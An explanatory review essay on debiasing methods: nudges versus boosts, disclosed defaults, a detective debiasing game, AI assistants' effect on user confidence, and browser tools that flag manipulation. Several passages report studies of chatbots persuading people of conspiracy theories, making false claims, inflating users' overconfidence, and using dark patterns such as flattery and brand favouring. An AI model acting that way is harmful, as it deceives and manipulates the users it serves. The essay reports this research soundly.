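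Smith and colleagues did not measure whether the adverts people saw afterwards were less persuasive. Deleting interests could even make adverts more persuasive if people remove Facebook's mistaken guesses, because the remaining profile is more accurate. Smith and colleagues suggest this greater accuracy as a reason for platforms to show such videos. Removing correct guesses would instead leave advertisers knowing less about people. The study counted the interests that people deleted but did not record whether Facebook had guessed them correctly.

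## Nudges, disclosed nudges and boosts compared

A defender who expects someone to make a biased choice can nudge them by rearranging the options, or boost them by teaching a skill, instead of showing them the prediction. In government trials, nudges have had much smaller effects than academic studies suggested. Nudges usually keep much of their effect when people are told about them. The effects of some boosts have lasted for months, but boosts work only for people who are willing to learn. Researchers have seldom compared boosts directly with nudges.

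### From 8.7 points to 1.4

In an influential 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments on nudges. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes as small to medium. At that size, the average person who gets a nudge does more of the desired behaviour than about two-thirds of people who don't.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Publication bias is the greater likelihood that studies with striking results will be published. Mertens and colleagues had found a moderate amount of it, but Maier and colleagues argue that no evidence remains that nudges work after properly correcting for it.

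To see how publication bias inflates an average, suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who claim a benefit from 20% to 21.4%. In a trial with 200 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the result up or down by about 4 points. Only about one such trial in 20 would show a statistically significant increase, and the average increase in those trials would be nearly 10 points. If journals published only those trials, the letter would look about seven times as effective as it is. With 12,800 people in each group, 79% of trials would show a significant increase, and the average in those trials would be about 1.6 points, close to the true effect of 1.4.

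DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found a similar gap. They obtained the records of every trial run by two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. This gave them 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including trials that no journal had published. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the nudge units raised it by 1.4. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, and that differences in the nudges themselves explain most of the rest.

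The nudge units' small but highly significant effect does not necessarily contradict Maier and colleagues, because a biased set of mostly small studies can fail to provide good evidence for an effect that larger trials detect. Corrections for publication bias are also uncertain. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) points out that assuming the wrong amount of bias produces a wrong estimate, and that nudge studies differ so much in their participants, designs and outcomes that their average is hard to interpret. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) drew a similar lesson from Mertens's data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

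Defaults seem to be more dependable than most nudges. In their review *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) favour teaching people skills over nudging them, but they accept that the evidence for defaults is robust and cite a meta-analysis that found no sign of publication bias in it. Defaults are also the nudge researchers have most often tried disclosing.

### Warning people about a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested this with an imaginary advance directive, a form that tells doctors which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. (The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.)

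People filled in a form on which they could accept or refuse each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, or leave the decision to someone else. The researchers had already ticked an answer for each treatment, and they randomly gave some people a form that favoured prolonging life and others one that favoured comfort. They told some people about the defaults before they filled in the form and the rest afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The researchers explained that another group had the opposite answers ticked, so people had little reason to take the default as a recommendation.

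The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults survive disclosure, and write that an early warning "weakened but did not wipe out" the default's effect. Their results suggest that the warning removed about two-fifths of the effect. Among people who received the warning, the default had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but when each treatment was analyzed separately, the effect was significant only for dialysis.

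The results for the blank form are more discouraging for a defender. By then, people knew the researchers had chosen their default at random, and changing an answer took almost no extra effort, yet the first form still affected what they chose. They may have wanted to be consistent, or the first form may have shaped what they thought they preferred.

The defaults had no effect on a broader question about whether people would rather live longer or suffer less. In every group, more than 75% chose less suffering. This fits with what *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes, that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed. But the participants were highly educated and were filling in a form that would never be used. In an earlier study of seriously ill patients completing real directives, defaults had a large effect on the broad question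 too.

### Influence or purpose

A notice can disclose that a default may influence people, or why somebody chose that default. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested these two kinds of notice separately in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* In the working-paper version, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10 and could give some of it to a fund that buys and destroys permits to emit carbon dioxide. Most saw one button for giving the default €8 and another for entering a different amount.

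| What students saw | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| €8 default, no notice | €3.24 | 20% |
| Notice that the default might influence them | €2.49 | 7% |
| Notice that it was meant to encourage larger gifts | €2.92 | 15% |
| Both notices | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly, and the notices did not seem to make students angrier or more likely to feel pressured. But each group had only 39 to 46 students. The first notice, which comes closest to exposing a bias, was associated with a fall of €0.75, about half of the default's effect. The 95% interval for that fall runs from roughly −€0.50 to €2.00, so the notice could have eliminated the default's effect or not reduced it at all. The researchers call this part of their results inconclusive.

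Pooling more experiments helps somewhat. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage may not be real. One way to correct for publication bias is to fit a line

effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

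where the standard error measures how imprecise each study is. If small, imprecise studies report larger effects, *b* is positive, and *a* estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Here *a* was −0.09, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.08. Another method, which models how likely a study is to be published given its *p*-value, raised the estimate to 0.40. When the researchers used only experiments that included a group without any nudge, they found no significant difference between open and hidden nudges.

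None of these estimates suggests that disclosure usually stops a nudge from working. But 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online survey. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues also mention several notices that went beyond disclosure and explicitly asked people to help the researchers, which gives people a reason to accept the default. The category that includes these studies showed an advantage of 0.23, while the averages for health, the environment and helping others were 0.05 or less.

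A Belgian office experiment has the same problem. In *Defaults at Work*, Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025) raised employees' adjustable desks to standing height every night without explanation, and the share of time that people worked standing rose from 1.8% to 4.9%. When they later explained the nudge by email and put signs on the desks, the share rose to 11.3%. However, the signs also asked people to leave the desks up, and the disclosed version always came second, after a week of raised desks.

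*Transparent by choice* reports that people complied more with online defaults when whoever set the default voluntarily explained its purpose. Websites use such defaults to get visitors to accept cookies that track them, so a company that wants to track people might also gain by disclosing this aim.

### Why knowing may not be enough

If a default still works when disclosed, disclosure has revealed the influence without making people resist it. One reason may be that people can't correct for an influence unless they know which way it pushed them and roughly how far. Someone filling in the advance directive knew that the researchers had ticked "comfort", but couldn't know what they would have chosen on a blank form. Telling people that they tend to accept defaults doesn't solve this problem. A more useful notice might ask them to choose before they see the default, or show them what the alternative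 would involve.

These experiments have two limitations. Most of the nudges served purposes that people could easily accept, such as protecting the climate, or no purpose at all, and people might resist a default more strongly if it costs them money. The notices also described the default rather than the individual, and nobody told participants that a model had predicted they would give in.

One of Loewenstein's co-authors, David Hagmann, told Carnegie Mellon University that nudges which work without deception raise no ethical concerns, but only if the default is "actually best for the individual". That condition matters a great deal when a seller sets the default, because the seller could disclose that it relies on customers' inertia, keep most of the profit and point to the disclosure if anyone complained.

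### Putting nudges and boosts in the same trial

Herzog and Hertwig argue that researchers should test boosts and nudges side by side, and they list only a handful of studies that have. In one, people chose meals from an imaginary delivery service. The most effective approach combined reflection with a default. Researchers asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then preselected the greenest meal. The study measured what people intended to order, so it doesn't show what they would eat.

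Celis and colleagues also found that a combination worked best. Some employees attended a coaching session on the risks of sitting, with practical tips, and planned when they would stand. Coaching alone had no significant effect. Adding coaching to the raised desks and signs brought standing time to 18.8%, compared with 11.3% for the desks and signs alone. The experiment had only eight departments, so differences between them could explain some of the gap. Still, the result is plausible, because a plan to stand is easier to keep when the desk is already up.

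A study in Stockholm student housing is a better test of lasting change. In *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation*, Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2026) assigned 140 participants to a nudge, a boost or neither for 24 weeks. The nudge compared people's electricity use with their neighbours' and added a smiling or frowning face. For the boost, people put stickers near appliances and scanned them each week for tips, such as how to defrost a freezer. The researchers expected the boost's advantage to grow as people learned more, but they report no strong change in the effects over time.

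Their design measures both people's knowledge and their electricity use, so it can distinguish a boost that failed because people learned nothing from one that failed because they didn't use what they had learned. But the boost group also saw charts of their own consumption, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the boost.

### What remains afterwards

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test for telling nudges from boosts assumes that behaviour goes back to normal when a nudge stops, but it doesn't always. Celis and colleagues describe an earlier study of raised desks in which standing rose from 1.8% to 13.1%, then fell only to 10.0% two weeks after the nudge ended and 7.8% after two months. In their own experiment, standing also remained above its starting level a week later. People may have formed a habit, or the nudge may have partly maintained itself, because anyone who leaves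 a shared desk up creates a new default for the next person.

Boosts should in principle have longer-lasting effects than nudges, but Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have looked for lasting effects. One of these studies followed patients taking opioids for chronic pain. Some used an interactive simulation of the drugs' benefits and harms, while others read the same kind of information in a table. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down on opioids or stopped taking them. Both groups received a boost, so the study shows that the format matters but doesn't compare boosts with nudges.

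Applying a skill to new tasks is harder still. Some boosts are narrow, such as teaching drivers to open the car door with the far hand so that they turn and look for cyclists. Others are meant to be general. Schoolchildren who learned to plan around obstacles to their goals became better at controlling their behaviour and at reading. This is encouraging, but planning is a very different skill from resisting a seller who has changed tactics.

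### Inoculation

Inoculation is a boost that prepares people for manipulation by showing them weakened examples of it. Herzog and Hertwig describe short videos that explain five common manipulation techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. In tests that included an experiment on YouTube, the videos made people better at recognising manipulation and more confident in doing so. They also helped people tell trustworthy from untrustworthy content and make better decisions about what to share.

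The last two results matter most, because people can catch more manipulation just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose someone flags 60 of 100 manipulative posts and 20 of 100 honest ones before training, and 80 and 40 after it. They catch a third more of the manipulative posts, which would look like success in a test that included only those. But they also flag twice as many honest posts, and they are no better at telling the two apart.

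Recognising a technique also doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A charity can use emotional language to describe a real famine. The chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false, which is not one of the five techniques in the videos. Lateral reading, another boost that Herzog and Hertwig recommend, may help more. It involves leaving a page to check what other sources say about it.

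Even a correct judgement may not change what someone does. In Sabour's experiment with manipulative assistants, the group that more often mentioned an ulterior motive switched to harmful options about as often as the other group. Inoculation still has a practical advantage over showing people their profiles, because a lesson about false urgency works the same way for everyone and requires no personal data.

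### Consent, effort and who gets protected

Supporters of boosts object that a nudge relies on the goodwill of whoever designs it. Herzog and Hertwig also draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who held that people are free only if they can examine their choices and goals. A default doesn't require people to do this. A boost works only if the person cooperates, so anyone who disagrees with its aim can ignore it.

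That need for cooperation is also a weakness, because people have to understand a boost and care enough to practise it. Herzog and Hertwig accept that this could favour people who are better educated. A subscriber who never gets round to cancelling is unlikely to finish a course on managing subscriptions, but a trial that ends automatically protects that person anyway.

However, some people find nudges harder to refuse than others do. Opting out takes attention too, and research cited by Loewenstein and colleagues has found that defaults have more influence on people of lower socioeconomic status. A default therefore affects them most, whether it helps or harms. Nudges also don't prepare people to deal with the next seller. Governments can set the default in a pension scheme, but companies set most of the defaults that people meet online.

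Boosts can also serve companies' interests by making harm look like the customer's fault. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, whom Herzog and Hertwig discuss, argue that industries avoid regulation by presenting social problems as individual weakness. Credit card companies, for instance, have pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools. Herzog and Hertwig reply that boosts should accompany regulation, which is often slow, and not replace it.

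The disagreement is partly about how people think. Researchers who favour nudges tend to see biases as hard to correct, so they change people's surroundings instead. Herzog and Hertwig believe that people reason well when they get information in a form they can use. Each view can be right for some biases. People quickly learn to restate a probability as a count, but the newspaper readers who understood their own inertia still failed to cancel.

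### Choosing a method for a predicted bias

Herzog and Hertwig consider a nudge questionable if people's goals are uncertain, vary widely or conflict, if it works only when hidden, if the designer may not be benevolent, or if the aim is to change behaviour permanently. By these criteria, a nudge suits a forgetful subscriber because almost nobody wants to pay for something they don't use. It is much less suitable for end-of-life care, where people want different things and a mistake is serious, so it would be better to explain the options and require an answer.

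The choice also depends on how accurate the predictions are. A default that ends every trial automatically needs no prediction, and a satisfied reader can continue with one click. If a defender sets defaults from each person's profile, a wrong prediction steers that person towards something they don't want, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that a notice would only partly undo this. A boost is safer when predictions are poor, because someone who doesn't need it can ignore it. It is also better when the person will face many different sellers who could exploit the same weakness, provided that they have the time and motivation to learn.

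People who know their own weakness can combine the two by nudging themselves. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of one sec, an app whose users list apps they want to use less. When they try to open one, it makes them wait a few seconds and asks whether they want to go on. After six weeks, users were opening the listed apps 57% less. A forgetful subscriber could do something similar by paying for trials with a card that expires after a month. The subscriber would still forget to cancel, but the subscription would end anyway, and no company would need to hold a profile of the subscriber.

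## Feedback and AI prompts aimed at a person's own biases

A defender can show people the mistakes their biases produce and teach them how to correct those mistakes. One training game that did this reduced several biases, and the improvement was still measurable two or three months later, though similar training has usually had smaller effects. People tend to think they are less biased than others, so they may reject accurate feedback. They also readily believe incorrect feedback when it is vague or flattering. AI assistants can correct people's answers and beliefs, but they can also make people overconfident.

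### A detective game that scores its player

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a computer game that took about an hour with a video half as long. IARPA, which later funded the research on misleading hackers, paid for the work and chose six biases that it thought affected intelligence analysts.

In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions based on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain three biases, the player guesses how biased their own decisions were, and the game shows them how biased those decisions really were. The player then does practice problems with immediate feedback. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes one type of problem, in which a cook replaces three ingredients in a cake, including sugar with honey,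 and the cake turns out well. The game teaches players to test whether the honey made the difference by going back to sugar and keeping the other two changes, instead of following the temptation to bake another cake with honey.

The video explained the same biases with acted examples and advice, but did not test or score viewers. A second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases. Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterwards, and 8 weeks later (12 in the second experiment). The first session had 243 people in one experiment and 238 in the other, and about four-fifths of them took the final test.

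The table shows how far each bias fell from its starting level, in standard deviations.

| Bias | Meaning | Game (straight after / later) | Video (straight after / later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | Seeing oneself as less biased than others | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking or reading evidence in a way that supports one's existing view | 1.09 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.26 |
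| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances | 1.12 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to the first information one sees | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.66 |
| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how typical it looks | 1.51 / 1.05 | 1.80 / 1.09 |
| Projection | Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.14 |

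Overall bias scores fell by 46% and 32% right after the two games, and were still 35% and 24% below their starting level at the final test. Scores fell by 19% and 26% right after the videos, and were 20% and 19% below their starting level at the final test.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times. The result for the bias blind spot is also hard to interpret because the test asks people how biased they are compared with their peers. Someone who has just spent an hour learning about their errors may rate themselves less favorably even if their judgment hasn't improved.

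The confirmation bias results are more convincing because players also improved on kinds of problem the game didn't teach. The game taught three of the six kinds on the test, and at the final test players did about equally well on those and the other three.

### What the personal score added

At the final test, the game had reduced four of the six biases significantly more than the video had. The difference was not significant for anchoring or representativeness. Morewedge and colleagues think personal feedback and practice explain the game's advantage, but say more research is needed. The game also lasted twice as long as the video and taught formal rules of logic and statistics. In the first experiment, half of the players stopped after one level, and their overall bias did not differ significantly from that of people who finished the game. Extra rounds of scoring and practice therefore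 seem to have added little. Researchers could test the effect of the score itself by giving everyone the same practice and showing only some of them their results.

The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. Immediately after training in the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of naming biases in written examples, while players scored 59. But the players' own answers were less biased. Being able to name a bias is evidently a poor guide to whether someone will avoid it, which is a problem for training programmes that measure their success by testing whether people can name biases.

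### A racing decision in class

People might apply such training only when they know someone is testing them for bias. To check this, Sellier and colleagues offered the first game to business students in Paris, then had them solve a case in an ordinary class, where nobody mentioned a connection to the game. In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race. The possible winnings made racing look attractive, but the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature. Students could see this only by comparing a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without them.

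Among the 182 students who had already played the game, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the 108 who had not. The published article, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but its figures work out at 19%, the number given in the journal's online abstract. The gap of 13 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 25, so the benefit could be large or very small.

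Students in Sellier and colleagues' study chose their own training dates instead of being assigned them at random, and those who trained before the case also did better on a short test of reflective thinking. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for these test scores and for grades. Students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, were probably more alike, and among them the effect was, if anything, larger (50% against 86%), but there were only 50 of them. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

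They also report that the effect did not fade significantly. Among the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 72% of untrained students. That difference is not reliable in a group this small, so it does not show a lasting benefit by itself.

Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but hardly any more reasons against it. They were also slightly less confident in their decisions. This caution could help someone facing a persuasive seller, but the case did not include one. A real seller could switch tactics if one failed, and most trained students made the wrong choice even without that pressure.

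### Smaller effects elsewhere

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student showed less bias than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of producing a distorted result, and there were some signs of publication bias. It is also uncertain whether the training reduced bias outside the classroom.

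This average is much smaller than most of the effects in Morewedge's experiments, but the two are not directly comparable because Morewedge measured change from people's own starting scores. The disagreement over particular biases is harder to explain. Swaryandini and colleagues found representativeness hard to reduce, but it fell more than any other bias in Morewedge's experiments. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by members of the review team, says that confirmation bias barely changed. They do agree that games worked better than lectures, and they think what mattered was making decisions and getting immediate feedback.

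A more recent study did find less confirmation bias after training, even without a game. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues trained 118 students and 71 experts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. In a session of about 40 minutes, participants heard a scripted lecture and worked through the motor-racing case as a group. Both experts and students showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on general ones. But this study had no untrained group either, and even after training the experts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

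### Seeing bias in everyone else

Feedback can help only if people accept that it applies to them. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about how the tendency to do so could have affected their answers, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

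Heerma van Voss and colleagues explain that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but judge others by their behaviour. People can see their own conclusions but not the process that led to them, so a biased judgement may feel fair.

People also seem to be poor judges of how biased they are. In Heerma van Voss's study, the bias blind spot had almost no correlation with confirmation bias, either before or after training. A company that offered training only to customers who thought they needed it would therefore miss many of the people it could help. Customers can also dismiss general predictions, such as "you tend to ignore evidence against your view" or a betting company's message that they gamble riskily. A mistake they made a minute ago is probably harder to dismiss, which may be one reason the game worked.

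A bias model might help people notice biases they overlook in themselves. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge found in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) that people saw more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in their own, and were more likely to correct them. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, people recognised bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions as readily as they did in other people's decisions. The effect also appeared when the researchers showed people their own ratings and falsely said an algorithm had made them.

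A shopping assistant could train a model on its user's past purchases, have the model choose among new offers, and ask the user to check its choices for mistakes. The user would see what the model predicts they would choose, without first having to admit a fault. However, a user who corrects the model's choices may not choose differently next time. An assistant that presented the user's own choices as an algorithm's would also be deceiving the person it was meant to protect.

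### A profile that fits everyone

People may also accept feedback that is wrong. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then gave them all the same written profile, presented as if it were based on their answers. Much of the text came from an astrology book, and it contained statements that suit almost anyone, such as having a good deal of unused ability. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

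When users say their bias profile is accurate, that is only weak evidence that it is. A better test would show some users a stranger's profile and tell them only afterwards. If they found it as accurate as other users found their own, the company would know that such ratings are poor evidence of accuracy.

In the earlier shopping assistant example, more than half of the warnings went to users who were not susceptible. If each warning described a personal weakness, those users would read something false about themselves. Some might believe it and become needlessly suspicious of good offers. A company could also exploit people's willingness to believe a profile by giving them a flattering one. People tend to accept praise and reject criticism, so they may find a false compliment more convincing than an accurate warning.

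### Getting the answer from an AI

An AI assistant can respond to someone's reasoning while they are still making a decision, either by asking a question or by giving its own answer. Danry and colleagues compared these approaches in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. People spotted more of the flawed statements when an AI asked them a question about the reasoning than when it explained what was wrong. However, the AI in this experiment was always right, and a question based on a mistaken analysis could mislead people.

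Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested how seeing an AI's answer affects people's answers and confidence. People answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated how likely they were to be right. They then saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, sometimes with the model's confidence, and could revise their answer and estimate. A control group could revise without any help.

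Before seeing the AI's answer, people were overconfident by about 4 percentage points. In a related experiment with the same kind of question, they were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. Seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. The models were overconfident by at least 20%, and showing the models' confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

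Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what people do with the answer. In a quiz, it clearly is. But suppose someone is considering an investment that makes money on average only if they have at least a 75% chance of being right. Without the AI, they are 70% sure and don't invest. With it, they are 80% sure and invest, although their real chance of being right has risen only from 66% to about 72%, which is still below the 75% they need.

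Both the improvement and the added overconfidence came from people who had been unsure of their answers. Those who had been more confident hardly changed in either respect, so the AI did little for people who were confidently wrong. The bias blind spot also makes these people the hardest to reach. The training game, by contrast, made Sellier's students slightly less sure of their decisions.

### Correction as persuasion

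An assistant that talks someone out of a mistake is persuading them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2% of them true and none false.

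This was open persuasion, which Susser and colleagues distinguish from manipulation, because the model gave reasons that people could examine. But its success doesn't show that AI is better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. A version without safeguards was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the ordinary version gave very similar results. People also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy.

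Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This is encouraging because the same rule would barely restrict an honest assistant. But the developer writes the instruction, and users can't see whether it is there or whether the model follows it. In Hackenburg's experiments, models told to use facts in their arguments still made many false claims, so an outside auditor would need to check the claims in a sample of real conversations. An audit like this would still miss an assistant that misled people by choosing which true facts to mention.

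### Debiasing the assistant

A user might try to get better advice by telling the assistant to be unbiased. That instruction targets the model's errors, whereas a question such as "what would change your mind?" targets the user's. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. The study gave each model the same task with and without something that might bias its answer, such as an irrelevant number, and sorted the biases into four families.

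| Family | Example | Change with debiasing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | 4.4% less accurate |
| Information processing | The order of two products changes the preferred one | About 1% worse |
| Social | A stereotype fills in missing information | 5.9% more accurate |
| Response | The model picks the first option in a list | 40.5% less dependent on position |

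The instructions helped with two families of biases, made little difference to a third and made results somewhat worse in the judgement family. These are averages for whole families, and the judgement family also includes sunk costs, base rates and a preference for the status quo. The difference may be because a model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list, whereas an instruction to be objective gives it no method for estimating a probability.

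Huang and colleagues also changed two of the models' internal workings directly. They represented each family of biases as a direction *v* in the model's internal activity, *h*, and subtracted some of it while the model was answering:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

*α* sets the strength of the change. The change reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%. But the learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones, so much of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in general. In Qwen, the change that reduced judgement biases also lowered scores on other tests by 19 points.

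Removing an assistant's biases would not remove those of its user, who, without the assistant, may still fix on the first price a car dealer mentions. A biased assistant could make matters worse, because the people in Sun's experiment became more confident even when the AI's answer didn't make them more accurate. To find out whether an assistant has debiased someone, researchers would have to test how that person decides after it is taken away, as Sellier and colleagues did with the game.

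## Software that flags manipulation as it happens

A program that monitors what someone reads can warn them about attempted manipulation as it happens, so they don't have to remember a lesson or study their own profile. Two such tools appeared in 2026. One marks manipulative phrases on web pages, but its makers have not tested whether it helps readers. The other monitors conversations with chatbots. In a small experiment, its warnings led people to follow fewer of a manipulative chatbot's suggestions, although hardly anyone reported noticing the manipulation. Neither tool uses a profile of its user, and both make a lot of mistakes.

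### Marking phrases on a web page

*Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes a Chrome extension that looks for 14 types of "cognitive bias triggers", meaning patterns in a text that set off a particular bias. Loaded language, for example, is supposed to trigger the affect heuristic, a tendency to judge things by the feelings they arouse. Repetition is supposed to trigger the illusory truth effect, a tendency to believe what one has heard before.

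Vigil tracks which post or paragraph is on screen as the reader scrolls. When the reader clicks "Analyze", Vigil underlines any triggers it finds, and hovering over one shows the name of the bias and an explanation. The reader can then hide the text or have a language model rewrite it in neutral words. The rewritten text replaces the original on the page and is marked as changed, and one click restores the original.

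Readers also choose where the analysis happens. The simplest option checks the text against a list of keywords and phrases, which takes less than a millisecond. The second runs a small language model inside the browser and typically takes 3.4 seconds, though long texts can take 16. With either of these, nothing leaves the reader's computer. The third uses a larger model that the reader has installed on the same machine, and the fourth sends the text to a company such as OpenAI.

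### How often Vigil is right

Kang and colleagues tested Vigil on 75 news articles in which other researchers had labelled 14 propaganda techniques. They had matched each technique to a bias that it might exploit. Using GPT-4o and the prompt that Vigil uses in practice, they report a precision of 0.626 and a micro-F1 of 0.533. Precision, *P*, is the share of reported techniques that are really there. Recall, *R*, is the share of the techniques present that the program finds. F1 combines the two, and "micro" means that the calculation pools all 14 types:

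*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Kang and colleagues don't give the recall, but it follows from the other two figures:

*R* = (*F*1 × *P*) / (2*P* − *F*1) = (0.533 × 0.626) / (1.252 − 0.533) ≈ 0.46

If a set of articles contained 100 techniques, Vigil would make about 74 reports, of which 46 would be right and 28 would be false alarms. It would miss the other 54 techniques. Kang and colleagues deliberately favoured precision because they expect false alarms to damage users' trust more than missed triggers, but more than a third of the reports are still false alarms.

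The scoring was also generous. It checked only whether Vigil named the right techniques for each article, so the program could underline the wrong sentence and still get full marks. The accuracy figures are for GPT-4o, which runs in the cloud. Kang and colleagues give none for the small model that runs in the browser, so readers who choose it for privacy can't tell how much accuracy they are giving up.

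A bigger problem is that the labels describe propaganda in the text, not bias in the reader. Vigil treats an appeal to authority as a trigger for bias, but an expert's advice is often a good reason to believe something. To show that a phrase triggers a bias, researchers would have to compare the judgements of people who read the text with and without it. Kang and colleagues say they know of no test set that links phrases to biases in this way. They also report no user study, so there is no evidence yet that Vigil improves anyone's judgement.

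### Who steers the reader of a rewritten page

Vigil also has an automatic mode that covers each new post until the language model has rewritten or hidden it, so readers don't see the original first. Kang and colleagues say that Vigil should support people's judgement, not replace it, and point out that every change is reversible. But this mode makes the rewritten version the default, and research on defaults suggests that many readers will leave it in place.

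The model might change a post that says "The council's disgraceful neglect has left our children breathing poison" to "Some residents have raised concerns about air quality". The new sentence is calmer, but it no longer accuses the council or says that children are being harmed. Kang and colleagues intend rewrites to keep the original meaning, but they have not tested whether they do. If Vigil is no more accurate on phrases than on whole articles, over a third of its automatic rewrites would change text that contained no trigger.

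A mark on each rewritten post shows that something has changed, so the rewriting probably isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. But readers have to restore the original to see what the model removed, and whoever supplies the model decides what counts as neutral for every post on the page. Underlining the suspect phrase, or showing both versions together, would leave more of that decision to the reader.

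### A watchdog for chatbot conversations

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects a dark pattern. A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks each exchange for five dark patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and harmful advice. When the dog barks, it names the suspected pattern and asks the user to think again, without saying what to choose.

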